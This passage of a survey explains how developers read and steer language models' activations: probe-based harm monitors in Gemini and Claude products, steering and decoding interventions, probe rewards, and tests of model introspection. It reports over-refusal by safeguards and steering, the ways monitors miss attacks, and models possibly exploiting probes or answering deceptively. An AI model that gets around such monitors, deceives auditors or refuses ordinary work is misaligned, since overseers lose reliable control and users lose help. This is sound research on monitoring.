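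Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. Training a probe on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers mostly trained on short prompts and tested whether the probes also worked on long ones.

| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 |
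| Attention pooling | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The mean fails because a short request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Attention pooling has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have a weight of 148 and every other token has a weight of 1. The harmful tokens make up 75 percent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but 0.3 percent in a prompt of 900,000.

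MultiMax avoids dilution by using several learned scoring vectors and keeping only the highest-scoring token for each. It almost never missed a harmful long prompt. But long prompts also contain more tokens that could get a stray high score, and one variant flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a compromise, rolling attention, for further tests. It applies attention pooling within every window of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest result, so a longer prompt doesn't dilute the score, and one odd token usually isn't enough to trigger the monitor.

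A similar rule did worse than the mean on high-stakes conversations. The two results are compatible because a request for an attack can fit in one sentence, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole exchange.

The chosen probe still made many errors. It missed 26 percent of conversations that became malicious over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. It also flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts. But it flagged only 6.7 percent of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 14.1 percent for Flash. In a combined score that weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe's error was 2.64 percent and Flash's was 2.04 percent, although the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

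Kramár and colleagues then paired the probe with the prompted classifier. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. Unlike Anthropic's system, it can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. This saves computation, but Flash can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes.

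### SingProbe, AERIC and the delay per token

Two open designs from 2026 read the answer as the model writes it. The *SingProbe Technical Report*, from Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab, describes a small attention network that reads three of the language model's layers. At every token, it scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer so far and the risk of hallucination. The team released versions for 29 open models.

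SingProbe modifies the training penalty from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. Early in training, the scores are mostly noise, so giving the highest-scoring tokens more weight can amplify random errors. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens almost equally until their scores start to differ. The team compared the methods on the same model and training data, using texts labeled to show where harmful content begins. The token-level AUROC was 0.923 with equal weights throughout and 0.948 with both the original penalty and SingProbe's. Concentrating on the highest-scoring tokens helps, but starting with nearly equal weights made almost no difference on this measure.

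The scores also partly predict whether an answer will become unsafe. The team took 500 partial answers that were still harmless and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2 percent of continuations became unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43 percent in the highest-scoring group. However, 350 of the partial answers came from harmful examples and 150 from harmless ones, so the probe may partly have been detecting a harmful request.

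*AERIC* tries to predict harm directly. One linear score estimates whether harmful content will start within a fixed number of tokens. A second detects supportive or cautious answers and counts against an alarm, and a third measures whether the answer is drifting in an unsafe direction given the prompt. The monitor combines them as

g = hazard − α · support + β · drift

where α and β set the weights, and then applies a moving average. The support score made the biggest difference on a collection of harmful advice, where it raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843. Without it, the monitor apparently confused firm but sensible advice with dangerous advice.

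*AERIC* raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64 percent of one set of harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, and within eight tokens for 58 percent. Most of these alarms came so early that the monitor was probably reacting more to the request than to the answer. The test also counts an alarm as a success even when the model was refusing.

Both monitors cause little delay. SingProbe increased the time between tokens by 0.18 to 0.45 percent, depending on how many requests the server was handling. Scoring the prompt as well delayed the first token by about 1 to 2 percent. On the same harmful requests, *AERIC* added about 29 milliseconds to 1.2-second answers of at most 64 tokens, or roughly half a millisecond per token. A separate streaming guard added about 15 milliseconds per token. Larger probes can also be fast. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*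 (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural probes that read every layer of a finished answer. Scoring an answer took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating it took over four seconds.

Monitors that need little compute still face the base-rate problem. On prepared answers to XSTest prompts, SingProbe had an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, and 1 is perfect. When the monitored model wrote its own answers, nearly all of them were safe, and F1 fell to 0.54 even though 98.7 percent of the classifications were correct. The labels for this second test came from a vote among three other detectors, so some of SingProbe's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

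### Probes in current products

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes that watch Claude's internal activity as it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes how they work in Fable, the version for the general public. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. That model's verdict and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, so after a false alarm the user usually still gets an answer, though a worse one. All these systems remain vulnerable to determined adversaries.

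Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards block some harmless requests, and says it chose a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking ability. Users had noticed such errors when Fable 5 came out in June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though this soon stopped. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the safeguards intervened in about 5 percent of ordinary queries.

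That 5 percent is a rough estimate, but it is a hundred times the 0.05 percent in the test on Sonnet 4.5. The earlier system was built to detect help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's safeguards also cover much of biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models, where most questions are legitimate. The number of false alarms therefore depends at least as much on what a company decides to block as on how well its probes work.

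According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic has since recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, and says the protection is just as robust. Harmful requests are rare, so most of the eliminated blocks were probably false alarms, but the figures don't show what share of the remaining blocks are correct.

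## Using a reading to change the output

The monitors in Google's and Anthropic's products withhold an answer or send the request to another model, but they do not change the monitored model's computation. Other systems use a reading to make the model abstain from a claim or correct it, to stop its reasoning early, to change its next-token scores or activations, or to supply the reward for retraining it. These interventions can repair an answer instead of only blocking it, but they are also more likely to change the model's behavior in unintended ways.

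Software can also constrain the output without reading any internal state. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program finds which tokens would keep the text valid under fixed rules, such as the syntax of JSON, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity before the softmax. In the earlier example, "Louisiana", "the" and "banana" had scores of 5, 2 and 0. If the rules forbid "Louisiana", its probability drops to zero and that of "the" rises from 5 to 88 percent. Grammar-constrained decoding can guarantee that a date field contains a date, but not that the date is correct.

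### Abstaining and stopping early

The simplest rule for abstaining, which needs no probe, is to decline to answer whenever the model gives its own answer a low probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that post-training undermines this rule. They tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, rising from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers, also stopped working, with its AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.51.

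A probe might catch errors that the output probabilities don't reveal. When Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B, it gave no early warning of confident errors, which emerged in the last 15 percent of the layers, as confident correct answers did. But the logit lens shows only which word the model is likely to produce next. The entity probes described earlier did much better than uncertainty measures on long answers. In an answer with 50 real entities and 10 invented ones, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B would flag about five of the real ones and six or seven of the invented ones at the threshold that flagged 10 percent of real entities. Almost every long answer would contain a flag, so it makes more sense to withdraw or correct individual claims than to withhold the whole answer.

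Software can also use a probe to stop a model's written reasoning early. After each step, the probe estimates the final answer from the activations so far. Once the probability of one answer passes a threshold, the software ends the reasoning and has the model answer. This saves computation without losing accuracy only if further reasoning would not have improved the answer, so the savings would depend on the task. Some reasoning may be unnecessary on the school and university questions where probes could partly predict the answer in advance. In the arithmetic problems, stopping before the model wrote out the values would probably produce wrong answers.

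### Contrasting late and early layers

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes the next-token scores by using the logit lens. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, started from the idea that early layers favor words that merely fit the sentence, while later layers add factual knowledge. The method therefore rewards words whose probability grows between an early layer and the last one:

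score(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_early(x)) if q_final(x) ≥ 0.1 × the highest q_final, otherwise −∞

Here q_final(x) is the model's normal probability for token x, and q_early(x) is the logit lens's probability at the early layer. For each new token, the software picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.50 at both the earlier and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding favors "Seattle". Under DoLa, "Seattle" scores log(0.50/0.50) = 0 and "Olympia" scores log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, so "Olympia" gets 89 percent after the softmax. The cutoff excludes words with a very low probability at the final layer. Without it, a word that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score higher than both cities.

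Chuang and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In four LLaMA models, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. But for the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of true answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent, and the combined share rose because the model declined to answer much less often.

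Later tests of DoLa found smaller benefits or none. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Steering off Course* that the original multiple-choice evaluation had left out the softmax and added up raw contrast scores over each answer's tokens, which can favor or penalize an answer for its length. With the softmax, DoLa raised the share of probability that LLaMA 7B gave to true answers from 0.41 to 0.52, instead of the reported 0.64. Among nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved clearly, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so contrasting a later layer with an early one does little to separate them.

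DoLa may still help some models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DoLa raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.5 to 36.8 percent, but that contrastive methods lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on FACTOR, another factuality test. Huang and colleagues tried DoLa and four other remedies against confident errors. None removed more than about 8 percent of these errors at settings that kept at least 97 percent of correct answers. A developer would therefore have to test DoLa on each new model.

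### Shifting attention heads towards truth

Inference-time intervention changes the activations themselves. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which move information between positions in parallel, and LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them in total. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output at every token of the answer:

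a′ = a + α σ θ

Here a is the head's output, and θ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. With σ = 0.2 and α = 15, the output moves by 3. The shift is always the same, so developers can build it into the model's weights, where it takes almost no extra computation.

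The share of true and informative answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For plain LLaMA-7B, it rose from 30.5 to 43.5 percent when the researchers used 5 percent of the questions to find the heads and directions. Putting those questions and their answers in the prompt worked better, at 49.5 percent, and combining both methods gave 51.4 percent. If the shift was too strong, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

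This method hasn't transferred reliably to newer models either. In *REAL* (2025), it raised Llama 2 7B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26.9 to 32.9 percent but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 40.2 to 24.5 percent. *REAL* proposes an improved method, so less careful tuning of the older one might explain part of the drop. The older method also applies its shift whether or not the model is about to make a mistake, so it can spoil answers that were already correct, as *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out. That paper's own method, which did better on TruthfulQA, uses probes during generation to decide whether to steer and how strongly, and can go back and rewrite recent tokens.

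### Steering only when a condition holds

Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore used two vectors. The condition vector c detects a type of prompt, and the behavior vector v changes the response:

h′ = h + f α v, where f = 1 if cosine(h, projection of h onto c) > threshold, otherwise f = 0

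For c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. This cosine would trigger the steering at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Once triggered, the steering continues for the rest of the answer.

Lee and colleagues found a condition vector for harmful requests by comparing activations for 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with those for ordinary instructions. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the cosine had to be above or below that threshold. Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content, or reverse a condition so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

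The method can only be as selective as its trigger. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applied it to toxic text in three small models, where the best triggers had F1 scores of only 70 to 73 percent. The triggers often failed to fire, which limited the reduction in toxicity, especially in Gemma 2 2B. A more elaborate trigger can also slow generation. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that detecting and steering during generation made inference take 1.85 times as long for one 4-billion-parameter model, but only 1.03 times as long for a 12-billion-parameter one.

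False triggers can go unnoticed because the usual capability tests rarely contain prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods, including this one, on harmful requests that the unsteered models had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. Steering could leave scores on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, nearly unchanged while making the models refuse many of the similar harmless prompts. *SteeringSafety* (2025) similarly found that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2 percent, but that steering refusal had substantial side effects on nearly every other kind of behavior tested, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

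### Limiting drift from the assistant persona

Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but a model can slip into other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged its activations for each one. They then subtracted the mean over the characters from the mean for the model's default behavior to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

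Drift away from the assistant persona doesn't always cause harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Still, a model's position on the axis in one reply correlated with how often it gave harmful answers in the next, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for the projection onto the axis:

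h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, an activation of (1, 5) becomes (3, 5), while (4, 5) stays the same. This method, called activation capping, was applied at every token in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 layers and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

With capping, the rate of harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a malicious character fell by nearly 60 percent. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In one conversation without capping, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama's reply endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

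Without capping, the harmful prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so a 60 percent reduction, though large for such a simple change, would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the replies harmful. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same tests, which may make the trade-off look somewhat better than it is. None of the four capability tests measures harmless role-play, such as writing dialogue for a villain, which capping might impair.

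The threshold also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation fell below the threshold set for English, so capping would shift activations even in ordinary replies. The shift would tend to be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not measure capped replies, so how much the shift would affect the answers is unknown.

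### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe and a steering vector solve different problems. A probe needs the direction that best separates two groups of activations, while steering needs a direction that later layers use. Li and colleagues compared several directions on the same attention heads in LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength for each:

| Direction of the shift | True and informative answers (%) |
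|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Probe's weights | 34.8 |
| Difference between the averages for true and false answers | 42.3 |

Suppose, for example, that activations for false statements average (0, 0) and those for true statements average (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear probe gives the second number eight times as much weight as the first because it separates the two groups more reliably. Moving (0, 0) along the probe's direction by the distance between the two averages leads to about (0.28, 2.22). The probe scores this point higher than the average true statement, but true statements rarely have activations near it. If later layers mostly use the first number, the model's answer will hardly change.

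A detector can also combine signals that have different effects on the output. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a single direction that separated truth from falsehood with 85 to 100 percent accuracy in domains ranging from logic to insider trading. But steering Llama 3.1 8B along such a general direction lowered the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 7 percent, while steering along directions specific to one domain raised them by about 5 percent on average. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction alone lowered the odds by even more. These effects are small, and steering mainly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favored.

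### Using probe scores as a reward

Retraining reaches deepest because it changes the model's weights. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own invented details. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, labeled the examples on which they trained the probes. The process has four steps:

1. One probe marks where each checkable entity begins and ends in a long answer, and another estimates whether the entity is invented.
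2. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software asks the model, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The software multiplies this score by the original model's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

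The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each doubtful claim, it sampled 32 responses and used the probes to choose one. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the retrained model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 13 came from the retractions and corrections, and 35 came from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which apparently made the rest of the answer more careful. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model produced about 31 percent fewer hallucinations. More than half of the benefit therefore didn't require retraining, and most of the benefit disappears if a developer deploys the retrained model without the probes.

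The system also leaves many errors in place. It caught 56 percent of the retrained model's hallucinations. Of those, it corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent, and handled the remaining 42 percent badly. Its main advantage is cost. Scoring the responses for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, while the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

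Training a model on a reading can make the reading a less reliable measure of the property it is supposed to measure. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the frozen original model's activations as it read the retrained model's responses, so training could not raise the reward just by changing the retrained model's internal representations. They used Gemini rather than the probes to judge the final results. The reward probes selected equally good responses whether they read the original model's activations or the retrained model's. The detection probes, which were not used to compute the reward, still worked on the retrained model, and 85 percent of their flags were correct.

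The researchers also checked whether the model had simply become vaguer. Without inserted corrections, its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini chose them 50.9 percent of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little; the largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2 percent.

These checks are good evidence that the model learned to handle errors better rather than to fool the probes. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final judgments using much the same prompts, so any consistent mistakes could have affected both. The researchers audited its judgments by hand to limit this problem. Training lasted only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to exploit the probes.

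## Readings compared with the model's own reports

Probes, lenses and decoders require access to a model's activations, while asking the model requires only a prompt. Auditors would need far fewer tools if a model's answers about why it refused a request, or whether it suspected a test, were reliable. But language models learn from enormous numbers of human accounts of thoughts and motives, so they can write a convincing account of their own whether or not it matches their internal state.

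### A testable definition of introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for an introspective report. First, the report has to be accurate. Second, it has to be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Third, the state has to influence the report internally, so a model that infers from its own odd replies that something is wrong doesn't qualify. Fourth, the model has to register the state before reporting it. This condition isn't met if researchers stimulate the word "love", ask the model what it is thinking about, and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love" only because that word has become the most likely one.

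The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. The other conditions give a workable definition. The state must cause the report that describes it, and it must be impossible to infer the report from the text alone.

Some apparent introspection may not require a model to read its own internal state. In earlier experiments, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and the classifiers predicted such labels at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have done the task without using their later activations.

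### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's main experiment, presented in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), avoids this problem by planting the state in the model. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, he then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. The other trials used the same prompt without the vector, so the prompt couldn't reveal whether a thought had been injected. A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that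 concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable layer and strength. The production versions of Claude reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" produced no extra "yes" answers, so the vectors didn't simply make the model say yes. The model also detected 18 percent of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it had detected nothing. This suggests it wasn't claiming detection just to get a chance to mention the concept.

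Most trials failed. With weak vectors, the model usually detected nothing. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it replied that it detected no thought, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". With strong vectors, the concept dominated the model's output or the output became nonsense. Even successful replies contained details that the experiment couldn't test, such as a thought seeming "overly intense".

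Another experiment tested whether the model could distinguish words it had intended from words inserted into its reply. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Opus 4.1, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations. The second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the word both times, so a report can depend on an internal state and still misstate what caused the output.

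### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500. The table's Qwen and Llama figures come from Lederman and Mahowald and give the result at the best layer for each measure. The Gemma figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and were measured at a fairly low injection strength.

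| Model | Injections detected (%) | Detected and named (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3 |

The zeros for Qwen and Llama come from only 30 and 50 trials, so the true rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 percent.

The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage, the ability appeared once training contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to features that produce "No" by default and to earlier features that suppress them when a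 thought is injected. Post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts, which would explain why removing the refusal direction improved detection so much.

Whether a model detects an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters stopped the injection before asking about it, so only stored attention data from earlier in the conversation could reveal it. When the model had read a document explaining how it might be able to detect injections, it detected 39.9 percent of them, with 0.8 percent false alarms. Without a document, the injection had a negligible effect. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asked a model that accepts images to distinguish injected concepts from visible objects. Deleting one sentence from the prompt cut its success from 34.7 to 10.0 percent, and asking about injected concepts before visible objects cut it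 to zero. None of these prompts caused a false alarm in 62 trials.

A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials include an injection and the model detects 20 percent of them without false alarms. Every "yes" is right, but 44 percent of the "no" answers are wrong.

### What the models notice

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. At many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, at one injection strength it said it felt that it had hands in 29 percent of coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the controls accounted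 for only part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. Even when the models could answer that the interference came from the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. The researchers conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general. They point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long could also detect injections, without monitoring anything in a richer sense.

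Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that a model's reports can contain more than a general signal that something is unusual. They injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to identify the position. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters averaged 44 to 66 percent correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With random vectors of the same length, the models scored below chance. However, the researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, and with one set of shuffled labels, Llama named a position in 87 percent of trials without any injection.

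Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but an auditor usually wants to know what a model is representing, and these models are much worse at reporting that than at detecting an anomaly.

### Asking a model and probing the same activations

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared probe readings with models' own reports. Ferrara altered the internal state of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, for example by rescaling activations, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007. Linear probes on the same activations, tested in two of the models, were right 95.8 percent of the time in one and 75.0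 percent in the other.

The probes learned from labeled examples, but the models had no training on the task. After Ferrara fine-tuned one of the models on 800 examples, it answered all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 with directions it had not seen in training. The models without this fine-tuning therefore seem not to have learned to connect the information to the answer. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

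These results show that a model's failure to report a change is poor evidence that its activations contain no trace of it. The J-space experiments support the same conclusion, since a model could track line length without holding it in a reportable form. The rescaling results don't contradict Lindsey's, because they came from much smaller models and rescaling an activation doesn't add a recognizable concept.

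### Describing a method learned without written steps

Explaining how it solved a problem is harder for a model than naming a planted concept. In 2026, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to do four tasks without written reasoning: sorting numbers, looking up values in two tables, solving chess puzzles and playing an invented board game. They then asked the models to explain their moves and state the rules. One rule of the board game was that a piece could capture its opponent only from certain "hot" squares.

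Both models improved at chess and the board game, but their explanations did not improve, and they typically justified their moves with false rules. They could explain sorting, somewhat unreliably, but increasing order is also the most obvious guess. In a version of the table task that required adding two numbers, a model often stated the rule correctly. This would have looked like introspection if the researchers had not found that the model guessed the rule about as often before any training.

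The researchers also let the models reason in writing while they learned the board game. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves. The training was narrow, and long training on chess damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. The models may therefore have lost the ability to explain their method, rather than lacked access to it. Larger models might do better.

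### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. In one task, the explainer received a direction from Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream and had to describe the texts that activate it. The researchers trained the explainers on labeled sparse-autoencoder features, then tested them on ordinary activations. Another model used each description to predict where the direction would be active, and the table shows the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

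| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score on ordinary activations |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map fitted in advance | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a random initial map | 12.6 |

The last three rows involve models with a different activation format, including two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, so the researchers trained a linear map to translate between formats. Fitting this map in advance nearly tripled the larger model's score. This result and the near tie between Llama-3.1-8B and its predecessor suggest that the advantage comes mostly from similar activations, and that being the same model adds little.

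In another task, the explainer received only text, so similar activations can't explain the result. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. A trained copy of Qwen got the full prediction right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a trained Llama. But a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer by processing the question. Singh and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on self-prediction, arguing that a model can predict its own answer better than outsiders can by simulating it, without inspecting its internal state. The advantage also isn't universal, since in the CHIVE experiments Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did.

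In all these tests, the target model stayed fixed and a fine-tuned copy of it produced the explanations. The tests are therefore better evidence for building text decoders from copies of the target than for trusting the target's reports about itself.

### Follow-up questions and outside readings

Suppose a prompt contains five small signs that it is a test, and a model registers each one without connecting them. If someone later asks whether the conversation was a test, the model can use attention to collect all five and answer yes. The answer may be correct, but the model reached it only after the question, which also suggested what to look for. A later question can't change an activation saved during the original response.

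A follow-up question also relies on the model answering honestly, and an auditor can't assume that a model suspected of deception will do so. Probes don't depend on the model's willingness to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder may also have an advantage on both counts.

That advantage is uncertain. A single activation can combine information from the whole preceding text, so a decoder can infer a lot from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could describe structure that isn't in the activation. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the target model, so it can share the target's associations and perhaps its learned tendency to avoid mentioning certain things.

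Decoders that answer questions are also sensitive to how the questions are worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into activation oracles, simple changes to a question shifted test scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

A linear probe has much less capacity to invent an explanation, but it detects only the property it learned. Ferrara's text-only observer is a useful control for both follow-up questions and decoders. It is an unaltered copy of the model that reads the visible text and answers the same question. If the observer does equally well, the answer from the follow-up question or decoder isn't evidence of access to the internal state.

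### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. It is most informative when the task is too long for a single pass through the layers. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, for example, the text was a partial record of the computation.

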